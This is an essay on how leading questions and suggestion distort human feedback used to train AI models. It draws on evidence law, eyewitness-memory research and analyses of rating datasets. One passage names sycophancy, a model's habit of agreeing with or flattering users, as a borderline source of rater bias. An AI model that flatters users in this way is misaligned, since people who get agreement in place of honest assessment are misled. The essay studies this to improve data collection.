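# Avoiding leading questions when eliciting human feedback for AI training

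## How human feedback is collected and what makes a question leading

In AI development, human feedback means people's judgments of AI output, such as which of two answers is better, whether a reply is safe, or whether a claim is accurate. Developers use these judgments to train and check models. Papers refer to the people who give feedback as annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. The term "rater" covers all of them and means anyone paid or invited to judge AI output or label data. Other people write the questions that raters answer and design the screens they use. Elicitation means everything between a rater's judgment and the recorded answer, including wording, options, display, instructions and any assistance.

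The form of a leading question pushes the answer in a particular direction without adding evidence about the matter asked. Courts have argued over such questions for more than 150 years because a lawyer who asks them can end up hearing his own words back from the witness. A developer who asks people leading questions can similarly get back answers that repeat what the questions suggested, and a model trained on those answers learns that bias too.

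### From a comparison to a training signal

The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model to predict which outputs people would prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them in place of human raters, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score higher.

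Most preference data come from pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two outputs and says which is better. The reason, according to Lambert in *Preference Data*, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A common rating scale has five points, from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Before training, developers commonly reduce each rating to a binary label that records only which answer won. Both answers can be wrong, since the winner only has to be better than the other one.

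The reward model gives each answer a number. To connect the numbers with the choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so raters should pick A in about 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, since only the difference matters.

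Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from raters' choices. The algorithm adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices that raters made. The penalty for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and a choice of B pulls the scores together more strongly than a choice of A pushes them apart.

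If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the fitted gap between the scores of A and B is about 1, whatever their reasons. The formula has no term for the wording of the question. Careless mistakes fall on both sides and partly cancel over many comparisons, but wording that pushes raters in one direction has an effect that does not cancel. The last stage of training then moves the language model towards whatever the wording favoured.

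### Where people still judge in 2026

Machines now do much of this work. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the final answer and supply the reward. In other areas, a language model can compare answers. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model reads two answers alongside a written principle and picks the one that is better and fits the principle more closely. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know how much of the preference data for the newest models comes from humans and how much from AI.

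People are still involved, though. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make the model misbehave).

Human judgment also enters through rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks that no program can check. Lambert prints a ten-item rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit, with criteria ranging from a hard rule (exactly five distinct artifacts) to looser principles such as clarity. Models write many rubrics, but experts still write some, and developers use these to judge the models' versions. *Rubricon* (2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, compares its output with rubrics by professionals,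 including a set that physicians wrote for health conversations and weighted by importance. According to *JudgmentBench*, it remains an open question whether a rubric that a model derives from a reference answer is as informative as an expert's in professions where experts dispute the reference answers themselves.

Human feedback is also used to test AI raters, the models that judge other models. *Rubricon* uses 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human preference label. *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) compares AI judges with human verdicts (A, B or tie) on 500 pairs of image captions, and takes the high agreement as support for using the AI judge in place of people. *PReMISE* (2026) audits AI judges on fit with preference data, reliability, resistance to manipulation and the soundness of the rubric's structure. Such tests rely heavily on a few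 hundred human answers. If the question that produced those answers favored one response, an AI judge with the same bias would score well, and the test would not reveal the problem.

Raters most often lack the knowledge they need when checking whether an output is correct. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two in-house annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked an automated pipeline that revised and compared answers. They marked some examples "unfamiliar" and reported that they could not guarantee the revisions had introduced no new faults. If the form had offered only "correct" and "incorrect", they would have had to guess when they were unsure.

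### What counts as leading

The definition above comes from the law, but it omits the examiner's desire for a particular answer. *Leading Questions on Direct and Cross-Examination* (Mazzara, 2013), a guide for Michigan trial lawyers, relies on a classic treatise by Wigmore. Wigmore describes an improper leading question as one that "suggests the specific answer desired" so strongly that the witness is likely to give it regardless of what he remembers. Desire matters in a courtroom because the examiner wants to win, but a feedback designer who wants honest answers still gets lopsided data if they accidentally write a lopsided question.

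When Wigmore wrote that "the form is immaterial", he meant the grammatical form. Almost any sentence can suggest an answer, or not, depending on tone, emphasis and the facts the speaker slips in. In the definition for raters, "form" includes all of these, along with the buttons and the page layout.

If a rater is checking an answer that gives the year a bridge opened, "The date is right, isn't it?" is a leading question. If the date is wrong, the question is also misleading, meaning that it leads to a wrong answer. Australian law treats the two separately. *Cross-examination of witnesses*, from the Australian Law Reform Commission (ALRC), describes one section that lets a judge disallow misleading questions and another that permits leading ones. For feedback, the two differ mainly in how visible the damage is. A question that leads to the right answer produces a correct label, but the developer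 doesn't learn what the rater would have said unprompted.

"How serious is the mistake in the date?" is a loaded question because it assumes there is a mistake. A rater who sees none has to reject that assumption before answering. The ALRC's *Examination of witnesses* quotes, in a note, the Australian statutory definition of a leading question, which includes questions that assume a fact still in dispute. If the rater has already said that the date is wrong, asking how serious the mistake is assumes nothing new.

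A closed question asks for a yes or no, or for a choice from a set of supplied options, while an open question lets people answer in their own words. "Is the date right, yes or no?" is closed but not leading. Lawyers confuse the two often enough that the National Association of Attorneys General (2021) devotes an article to the subject, *Is a Closed-Ended Question Inherently a Leading Question?* In most American jurisdictions, it is not. In California, a yes-or-no question is leading only if the examiner is obviously suggesting one of the two replies. Iowa's courts have ruled both ways since the nineteenth century, and Indiana's treat a closed question as leading when it contains a material fact and a yes or no would settle the matter. Open questions can also be leading. CLIC's *Examination in chief*, a Hong Kong guide to the law, gives the example "what vehicle were you driving last night?",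 which assumes that the witness was driving.

Last, the instruction "Check the date and ignore the style" directs the rater's attention without suggesting a verdict. Mazzara quotes a New Jersey court's 1961 observation that every question leads in a sense, since it has to direct the witness's attention to something. In practice, directing attention and suggesting a verdict can be hard to separate. Developers are entitled to set a standard by telling raters to count thoroughness in an answer's favour. But if the guidelines add that "longer answers are usually more thorough", they begin to suggest the verdict, and the developer cannot then cite the results as evidence that people like long answers.

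### Why courts allow leading questions to some witnesses

Under Rule 611(c) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers should not ask leading questions on direct examination (questioning a witness their own side called), except as necessary to develop the testimony. They ordinarily may ask them on cross-examination (questioning a witness the other side called).

Mazzara warns that a leading question on direct examination may plant a false memory, or that a friendly witness may just repeat the lawyer's view of the case. Both are less likely on cross-examination, when the opposing lawyer asks the questions. *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, a passage from a legal text on evidence, explains that the law assumes the witness is less susceptible to suggestion then.

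The exceptions show that courts consider the witness's relationship to the questioner, not just whether the questioning is called direct or cross-examination. According to the committee notes in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2010), a judge can refuse leading questions when the cross-examination is one "in form only", as when a party's own lawyer questions him after the opponent called him to the stand. Under New South Wales' *Evidence Act 1995*, judges must weigh whether the witness shares an interest with the cross-examiner. Conversely, lawyers may lead a hostile witness on direct examination.

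Lawyers may also ask a child witness leading questions, which fits poorly with the theory that the rule exists to prevent suggestion. The ALRC reports that suggestive questioning harms children's recall and that repeating a question can make a child change a correct answer. Courts accept that risk because they might otherwise get hardly any testimony, so the rule serves partly to limit suggestion and partly to get evidence. The rule also relies on a judge and an opposing lawyer who can object. A rater works for the side that asks the questions, and normally nobody is there to object.

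### Three test cases

The wording of "Which answer is more helpful?" cannot favour either answer, because it stays the same when the two are swapped. It does assume that one answer is more helpful, so a rater who sees no difference needs a tie button. Arena, a public site where users compare models, has offered one. The question also sets helpfulness as the standard, which is a fault if the developer wanted to know about accuracy, but a separate one from leading the rater.

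The question "The AI says this is correct. Do you agree?" is leading because it gives the rater one answer and makes agreeing the easiest response. The AI's verdict can be useful evidence to someone who only wants the best guess about the answer, especially if the AI is right nine times in ten. But a developer who collects human judgments to train or check the AI is testing that verdict. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a rater who always agrees with it will be 90 per cent accurate but catch none of the ten errors, and the developer will only get the AI's opinions back, labelled as human judgments. A quoted source or a line of working would be different, because the rater could check it.

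A persuasive but wrong answer shown under a neutral question is the hardest of the three cases. It may well fool the rater, but the question is not leading, because the influence comes from the answer the rater has to judge. Lambert lists several biases of this sort: raters favour long answers, certain formatting and strong openings. Rewording the question may do little to reduce these biases, but more time, more expertise or better tools might help.

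The boundary depends on the task, however. If the same persuasive text appears beside another answer, as a model's comment on it, the text becomes part of the elicitation. Sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, is also a borderline case. If a rater writes a prompt that reveals an opinion and then judges the replies, the rater has given an advantage to any reply that echoes the opinion. Lambert reports that it is still an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

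### Where suggestion can enter

A developer can pass a suggestion to a rater in at least five places.

- The wording of the question. A single verb may be enough, as the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus found with eyewitnesses to car crashes.
- The options. Without a tie or an "unfamiliar" button, a rater who has no view must invent one.
- The display, meaning which answer comes first, how the page formats it, and even how fast it appears. Users sometimes think a model less intelligent when it replies too quickly. Lambert calls interface design "more of an art than a science", since few people have studied how small changes affect users.
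- A suggested answer: a label, score or verdict, usually from a model, that the rater sees before answering.
- The expectations of whoever asks. These can reach raters through guidelines, worked examples and comments on early work. In the typical contract that Lambert describes, data arrive in weekly batches, the first weeks serve for calibration, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. Calibration of that kind can teach raters to follow the instructions. It can also teach them which answers the buyer hopes to see, and the finished data may look the same in both cases.

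## How suggestion changes what witnesses report

Courts restricted leading questions long before anyone measured their effects. A few psychologists studied these effects in the early twentieth century, but the modern experiments began in the 1970s, when Elizabeth Loftus started showing people films of accidents and questioning them afterwards.

### The car-crash experiments

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students wrote an account of what they had seen and then answered specific questions about it. Nine students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?" Four other groups of nine read the same question with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" in place of "hit".

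Students who read "smashed" gave a mean estimate of 40.8 miles per hour, compared with 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The actual speed made less difference than the verb. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the mean estimates were 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, 36.2 for one at 30, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two at 40. The students evidently had little idea how fast the cars were going, so they had little reason to resist a hint.

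Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. The verb may sway a student who is torn between 30 and 40 mph, changing the answer but not the memory. Or the verb may change the memory itself, so that the student recalls a more violent crash. In that case, students should also "remember" other details that fit a violent crash but weren't in the film.

The second experiment tested this on 150 students, who watched a film of less than a minute that included a four-second crash. Fifty read the speed question with "smashed", fifty read it with "hit", and fifty got no speed question. The mean estimates were 10.46 mph for "smashed" and 8.00 mph for "hit". A week later, without seeing the film again, the students answered ten more questions, including "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed no broken glass, but sixteen students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the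 "hit" group and six in the group with no speed question.

Everyone read the same question about glass, and it contained no hint about the force of the crash, so the earlier wording must have had a lasting effect. Part of that effect came through the speed estimates, since students who had guessed higher speeds said yes more often. But among students with similar estimates, those who had read "smashed" were still more likely to report glass, by about 12 percentage points on average. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the students had merged what they saw with information from the speed question and could no longer separate the two.

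That conclusion goes a little further than the data. A student with no memory of glass might have remembered the word "smashed" from the week before and reasoned that smashes break glass. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan reports Loftus's later recollection that the students may have heard glass breaking, though they did not see any. All three groups watched the same film, so a sound can't explain why the "smashed" group said yes more often, but it could mean that those students based their error partly on something they had heard.

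### Attempts to repeat the speed result

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the speed result, though textbooks present it as settled. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list three teams, in 1978, 1988 and 2021, who found no effect of the verb. Other teams found an effect only when the setting of the accident was unfamiliar, or only among seventh and eighth graders. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records another failed replication from 2017, in which Goldschmied and colleagues varied the words for a collision in sport.

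Holmes and colleagues then ran the test themselves online, with 1,204 people and a nine-second clip of a crash. Two of their experiments compared "smashed" with "hit", and a third compared "smashed" with "contacted". None showed an overall difference in speed estimates. The team suspected that earlier replications had failed because they left out the written account that Loftus and Palmer's students produced before answering, but restoring it made no difference.

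They also asked people what speed each verb implies, using a sentence about an unrelated accident. The table compares answers from the first group they asked with the estimates from 1974.

| Verb | Mean speed estimate after the films, mph (Loftus and Palmer) | Speed the verb implies, mph (Holmes and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| smashed | 40.8 | 60.9 |
| collided | 39.3 | 49.8 |
| bumped | 38.1 | 18.7 |
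| hit | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| contacted | 31.8 | 20.7 |

In the 1974 study, students who read "bumped" guessed higher speeds than those who read "hit", though people now think "bumped" implies the gentlest contact of the five verbs. That order is unexpected if the verb's force drove the estimates. Usage may have shifted in fifty years, but with only nine students per verb, chance could also have shaped the order.

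The null results have limits too. Holmes and colleagues used one clip, tested people at home, and suspect that viewers today have seen so many filmed crashes that one more makes little impression. They did not repeat the question about broken glass. In an exploratory analysis, people who wrote short descriptions of the crash were more likely to give speed estimates in line with the verb than people who wrote long ones, which fits the idea that suggestion works best when memory is weak. Zwaan and his collaborators are preparing a much larger replication in about twenty languages, and have had to consider, among other things, whether a correct translation of "smashed" also conveys the same force. For now, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the claim that a single verb shifts a speed estimate.

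### The misinformation effect

Stronger evidence that suggestion changes reports comes from experiments that supply a false detail outright. People first see an event, such as a series of slides in which a man handles a hammer. Later they read or hear something about it. For some people this includes a wrong detail, such as a screwdriver, while the comparison group reads only about "a tool". Everyone then takes a memory test, which usually asks them to choose between the hammer and the screwdriver. The misled group chooses the screwdriver more often.

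Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, describe many hundreds of studies of this kind, in which people came to report a yield sign instead of a stop sign, or a brown jacket instead of a green one. The false detail can come from another witness, a news report or a question that presupposes it. For example, someone asked how fast the white car was going when it ran the stop sign will be thinking about speed, and may accept the stop sign without checking it.

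The effect grows as the original memory fades. When a false detail comes long after the event, people are less likely to notice that it conflicts with what they saw. Viewers of a filmed burglary also accepted false details more readily when the questioning introduced them three times rather than once. People who watched an event while short of sleep were more susceptible, and those who scored well on intelligence tests were less so. But even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in exceptional detail, accepted misinformation about as often as everyone else.

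### Three explanations for the same wrong answer

Suppose a witness saw the hammer, read about the screwdriver, and now reports a screwdriver. At least three different things could have happened.

Reading about the screwdriver may have damaged the witness's memory of the hammer. Some psychologists thought that the new detail overwrites the old one, while others thought that the old one survives but can't be retrieved. Either way, the witness would not recall the hammer, even if the question asked afterward was neutral.

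The witness may instead have lost track of the source. They remember the word "screwdriver" from the text, forget having read it, and believe the screwdriver was in the slides. They may still have a memory of the hammer as well. This witness is sincere, but might correct the mistake if asked "Did you see that, or did you read it?"

The suggestion may also change the witness's answer without changing their memory. Perhaps the witness remembers the hammer but assumes that the experimenter knows better. Or perhaps the witness never noticed the tool and, having to tick something, picks the only one that anyone has mentioned. Psychologists call cues about which answer an experimenter wants "demand characteristics". A "don't know" box might be enough to prevent the error when the witness never noticed the tool, but a witness who defers to the experimenter may need a questioner who seems less sure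 of the answer.

All three witnesses marked the same answer. Until the mid-1980s, most researchers took that answer as evidence that a witness's memory had changed.

### McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the usual test could not support this conclusion, because the misinformation effect would appear even if nobody's memory had changed. Suppose, for example, that 40 of 100 witnesses remember the hammer and 60 remember nothing about the tool. Without misinformation, the 60 guess between the two options and half are right, so 70 witnesses answer correctly. Now suppose another 100 like them read about the screwdriver. If 30 of the 60 with no memory of the tool recall what they read, they will choose the screwdriver. The other 30 guess and 15 are right, so 55 witnesses answer correctly. Accuracy is 15 percentage points lower, even though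 the misinformation made nobody forget the hammer.

McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test. They asked people to choose between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had seen or mentioned. In the invented example, the 30 witnesses who recall the screwdriver can no longer choose it, so they have to guess. Fifteen guess correctly, and the total returns to 70. But if the misinformation had damaged memories of the hammer, the misled group should do worse on this test too. In their experiments, the misled group did no worse, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that the original memories were intact.

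Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was not sensitive enough to detect a small loss. In the invented example, if the text had erased the hammer from 10 of the 40 witnesses who remembered it, those 10 would guess, 5 would still be right, and the score would drop only from 70 to 65. Benzing, a student at the University of Washington, tried a finer measure, in which people spread probability points over four tools according to how sure they were. On this measure, misled people did worse even when the screwdriver was not among the options, but the effect was much smaller than on the usual test. Loftus and her co-authors therefore accepted that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never stored the original detail and lean towards the one they were given.

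Loftus and colleagues also based an argument on blended answers. In an earlier experiment by Loftus, people saw slides of a green car driving past an accident, and some were later told, falsely, that it was blue. They then picked the car's colour from a wheel of 30 strips. Some misled people picked blue, but others picked a bluish green that was in neither the slides nor the suggestion. A witness who was only repeating the suggestion would have no reason to pick that colour. McCloskey and Zaragoza replied that people who remember both colours might deliberately choose a colour in between. Loftus and colleagues found this hard to believe because people held to their blended answers with such conviction. That conviction is evidence against deliberate compromise, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the memory changed or the witness lost track of its source, since the witness would be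 sure of the answer in either case.

Part of the dispute was about the answer options. In *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, Tversky and Tuchin (1989) replaced the forced choice with a separate yes-or-no question for each object. A witness can then say yes to both the hammer and the screwdriver, or to neither, whereas a forced choice would record either response as a choice of one object.

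It is also uncertain how many people merely go along with the suggestion. In a 1978 experiment designed to identify them, Loftus could clearly place only 12 per cent of misled participants in that group. That figure covers people who responded only to what the experimenter seemed to want. It leaves out those who had no memory of the detail and adopted the suggestion in good faith, the group McCloskey and Zaragoza's argument depends on most.

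By the end of their reply, Loftus and her co-authors doubted that anyone could settle the question, because an observer can't distinguish an intact memory that a person can never reach from no memory at all. But both sides accepted that suggestion changes what people report, and disagreed only about why. Courts and researchers have only those reports to rely on.

### Yielding and shifting

The experiments described so far compare groups. Gísli Guðjónsson, an Icelandic psychologist and former detective, wanted to measure how suggestible an individual is under questioning, partly because courts often called him as an expert witness on that point. In 1983 he created what is now called the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale.

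The examiner reads a short story aloud, and the person recalls as much of it as possible, for up to 40 points. The examiner then asks twenty questions about the story, fifteen of which suggest something false. Each suggestion the person accepts adds a point to the "yield" score, which measures the influence of the suggestive questions. Next, however many mistakes the person made, the examiner tells them to go over their answers again and correct the mistakes. Each clear change of answer adds a point to the "shift" score, which measures the effect of criticism.

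In a sample of 195 people, the mean yield was 4.9 out of 15, so people accepted about a third of the false suggestions on average before any pressure. After the criticism, they accepted an average of 6.9. The mean shift score was 3.6.

Guðjónsson's scale adds yield and shift into a total score, which critics think is a mistake. Across several studies the correlation between the two was close to zero, ranging from −0.23 to 0.28, so a person who gives way to leading questions is not especially likely to give way to criticism. Similarly, Richardson (1995) matched 65 young offenders with adult offenders on IQ and memory, and found that the juveniles accepted no more leading suggestions than the adults but changed their answers much more readily after criticism. Shift is also less reliable than yield, and some researchers would keep only yield.

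A second complaint is that the scale partly measures memory. People who recall less of the story score as more suggestible, perhaps because they have less to check a suggestion against. This makes the scale a questionable measure of suggestibility in people with intellectual disabilities, who tend to remember little of a story that has nothing to do with them. They are significantly less suggestible when researchers test them on events that matter to them.

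The scale also cannot distinguish belief from compliance, which is a form of the problem McCloskey and Zaragoza raised. Mastroberardino (2013) tried to separate them by asking people afterwards where each detail had come from. Compliance was more common overall. People had come to believe some of the false details from the first round of questions, but when they changed their answers after criticism, they were mostly going along with the examiner. Courts have disagreed about the scale. In 2001 the Massachusetts Appeals Court found no evidence of its scientific validity in the case before it, while in 2003 the Oregon Court of Appeals held that an expert's testimony about a defendant's results met the threshold for admission.

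### When leading questions do little harm

Leading questions did not always lower accuracy in two online experiments at the University of Warwick. Participants watched a sequence of pictures in which a woman steals things from a university department, then took a first memory test. Three to five days later they answered questions in the style of a cross-examination. Some were simple, such as whether it was right that certain lockers were blue. Others were leading, such as a statement that the lockers were purple, followed by "isn't it?" Participants who disagreed were sometimes told that most people had said purple, and that those people were right, "aren't they?"

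In the first experiment, 151 people correctly answered 72.7 per cent of the simple questions and 72.6 per cent of the leading questions that suggested a wrong answer. In the second, with 352 people, every leading question suggested a wrong answer, and people did better on these than on the simple ones. When told that most others disagreed, they changed only 13 of 255 answers. People were less accurate on questions containing "not" than on leading ones, apparently because those who remembered correctly were unsure whether to say yes or no.

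The gain in the second experiment may have little to do with memory. The correct answer to every leading question was "no", so a participant who distrusted the phrase "isn't it?" and always said no would have scored full marks. Selection also partly explains the high accuracy after the added pressure, because only people who had already answered correctly received it. The lack of harm in the first experiment is harder to dismiss, because half of its leading questions suggested the right answer, and a habit of saying no would have produced wrong answers to those.

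The experimenters first suspected that so many awkward questions had made people wary. In the second experiment, they cut the awkward questions from sixteen in twenty to four in twenty, but people resisted just as well. Their preferred explanation is the order of events. In the usual misinformation experiment, the false detail arrives before anyone has tested the person's memory. At Warwick, participants had already recalled the pictures and committed to answers. Other research has found that an early recall test protects people against later misinformation.

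The suggestion was also obvious. "The lockers were purple, weren't they?" invites a person to think about the colour and disagree, whereas someone asked how the thief forced open the purple lockers will tend to think about the method and overlook the colour. Loftus and colleagues, in their 2025 history, say that one reason people accept misinformation is that they don't notice a conflict with what they remember. A blunt leading question makes that conflict easy to notice.

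However, an early statement does not always protect witnesses. In an experiment by Valentine and Maras (2011), adults watched a mock crime, some picked up false details from a fellow witness, and all gave a statement. Four weeks later, a trainee barrister who had been told which four points it would help the client to change cross-examined them in person. Seventy-three per cent changed their answer on at least one point, and the accuracy of their statements fell by 26 per cent. These witnesses had waited longer than the Warwick participants and faced a live questioner who was trying to persuade them, whereas the Warwick participants could disagree with a sentence on a screen without social consequences.

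Children find it even harder to disagree with a questioner. When barristers put seven false suggestions to children aged six to eleven, 94 per cent agreed with at least one. Children assisted by a registered intermediary, a professional trained to help vulnerable witnesses communicate, agreed with the barristers significantly less.

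## How far findings about witnesses apply to raters

It is tempting to apply the lessons of witness research directly to people who rate AI output. Spelled out, the argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Suggestion changes what witnesses report.
2. The same causes operate in raters.
3. A less leading question would have recorded something truer.
4. Developers should therefore collect feedback the way good interviewers collect testimony.

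There is strong evidence that a false detail in a question affects witnesses' answers, but the evidence that changing only a verb does so is weak. People also often resist obvious suggestions, at least when nobody is pressing them in person. A developer who relies on this research therefore has more reason to look for hidden assumptions in a question than for loaded verbs. It is less certain that the findings apply to raters, because raters can see what they are judging and some are not reporting a fact at all.

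### Suggestion when the text is on the screen

A witness has to remember the crash, but a rater normally has the answers on the screen. If a question implies that one of them contains an error, the rater can check. The dispute over whether suggestion erases a memory or only hides it therefore matters little for rating. Memory does matter when the material is too long to reread or is no longer on the screen.

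Compliance doesn't depend on memory, though. A witness who contradicts a barrister risks an unpleasant exchange, and a rater who contradicts a client may lose work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reports that when OpenAI chose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, agreeing with the developers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against a candidate. Raters who know of or suspect such a rule have good reason to guess what the developers think.

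Raters also have more reason than witnesses to save effort. Comparing two long answers properly may take several minutes, while following a hint takes seconds, and a rater may have a long queue of comparisons. Having the text on the screen protects raters from suggestion only if they read it. Suggestion probably changes what raters bother to check or are willing to say more than it changes what they believe.

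### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Witnesses answer questions about facts that don't depend on what they say, such as whether a thief held a hammer. Some rating questions are similar, like whether an answer gives the right date. But "Which reply do you prefer?" asks about the rater, who may not have had a preference before being asked.

*Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies two older lines of research to RLHF. In the first, from 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions at different times. For many people on many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no view on the matter. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant,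 and survey results can change dramatically when "don't know" is an option. Even well-informed people give them when they have never considered the question.

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often construct a preference while answering, out of whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. For example, someone may choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to score them. People also choose differently when they read that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller argued that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from the few that come to mind.

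A question can influence both kinds of answer, but in different ways. A rater with a non-attitude has nothing to weigh against a hint, while a rater who is constructing a preference has reasons, and the question affects which ones they think of.

Raters can also disagree because they read a word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Asking each rater again would not reveal this, because each would give the same answer. Something similar may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where raters judged how similar two texts were. Individual raters were highly consistent when they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order. But agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

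### What a leading question can contaminate

The argument against asking witnesses leading questions applies almost unchanged to raters when the question concerns a fact. A leading question distorts the rater's answer if it moves it away from what the evidence supports, and a developer can measure the distortion by checking the answer against a reference work.

A developer can't look up a rater's settled preferences in a reference work, but someone who has disliked emojis in work emails for years will probably say so next week too, even if the question is worded differently. If a leading question makes this person say something else, it has contaminated the answer, and the developer can detect that by asking again in other words.

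Findings about witnesses are harder to apply when raters form their preferences on the spot. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a person whose dog has died. One offers sympathy, and the other explains how to tell the children. The rater will probably pick the sympathetic reply if asked which is more comforting, but may pick the practical one if asked which is more useful. If asked only which is better, the rater has to choose a standard and may use the first one that comes to mind. The neutral wording doesn't reveal a truer preference, because the rater had none before being asked.

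Developers still have to choose a question based on what the answers are for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Raters may apply the developers' own judgment to cases the developers have no time for. A question such as "Which best fits company policy?" is then appropriate, and guidance is part of the job. Raters may instead supply independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, and a hint about the developers' opinion would make that evidence less independent. Or raters may have the authority to decide, as a small legislature representing the public. If the developers steer that decision, they take back authority they claim to have given the raters.

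The same hint can therefore be legitimate in one project and contaminate the ratings in another, and many projects never specify which kind they are. Coyne cites the instruction that InstructGPT raters make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left open whether raters should apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

Steering raters can even improve the data. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a question worded to favour one model of how people form preferences produced more useful training data than a neutral question did. The advice to collect feedback like testimony is therefore sound for facts and mostly sound for settled preferences. But for preferences formed on the spot, it omits the hardest decision, which standard to ask raters about.

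### Ratings that change when the question does not

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in two public datasets for evidence of how often raters lack a settled preference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings by 1,500 people who talked with language models about topics of their own choosing. At the start of each conversation, they saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline prompts.

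In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs, about 20 per cent of the similar pairs they counted, in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to very similar material. In about half of the 136, however, the person was rating two different answers to the same prompt, and preferring one answer to another is not inconsistent. Requiring the same prompt, answer and model left 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, which the researchers sorted by hand.

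| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact, such as confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

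The rater may have given the scores of 10, 50 and 100 by comparing answers, since it is hard to imagine a view about greetings that would justify all three. PRISM showed the opening answers together, so a plain greeting could get a low score beside a warmer one and a high score beside a clumsy one.

Some of the repeats may not come from separate occasions. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from one model at a time, and these could be identical. One rater thanked a model for investment advice and scored the same polite reply at 100 and at 50. People seldom send exactly that message twice, so the rater may have been scoring both copies on the same screen.

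The classification is also partly circular. The researchers decided whether a case was a non-attitude by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They reported that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, which their method nearly guaranteed. They also classified only inconsistent ratings, so their figure of 57 per cent for non-attitudes is not an estimate for ratings in general.

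PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent. On the equivalent pairs, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for a way to raise a nuclear reactor's power while bypassing its safety systems.

The averages for each pair are more informative about suggestion than the extreme cases. The reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so one wording made raters as a group more alarmed. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software produced almost as many large gaps, but their averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because individual raters differed widely in both directions and the differences cancelled out. Only the reactor pair shows a one-sided shift that would remain after averaging over many raters.

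"Equivalent" also overstates how similar the prompts were. The software used to find similar prompts accepted a similarity score of 0.7, where 1 means identical. One pair consisted of two equally harmless but different questions: which degrees are common among Goldman Sachs executives, and where the bank's chief executive went to college.

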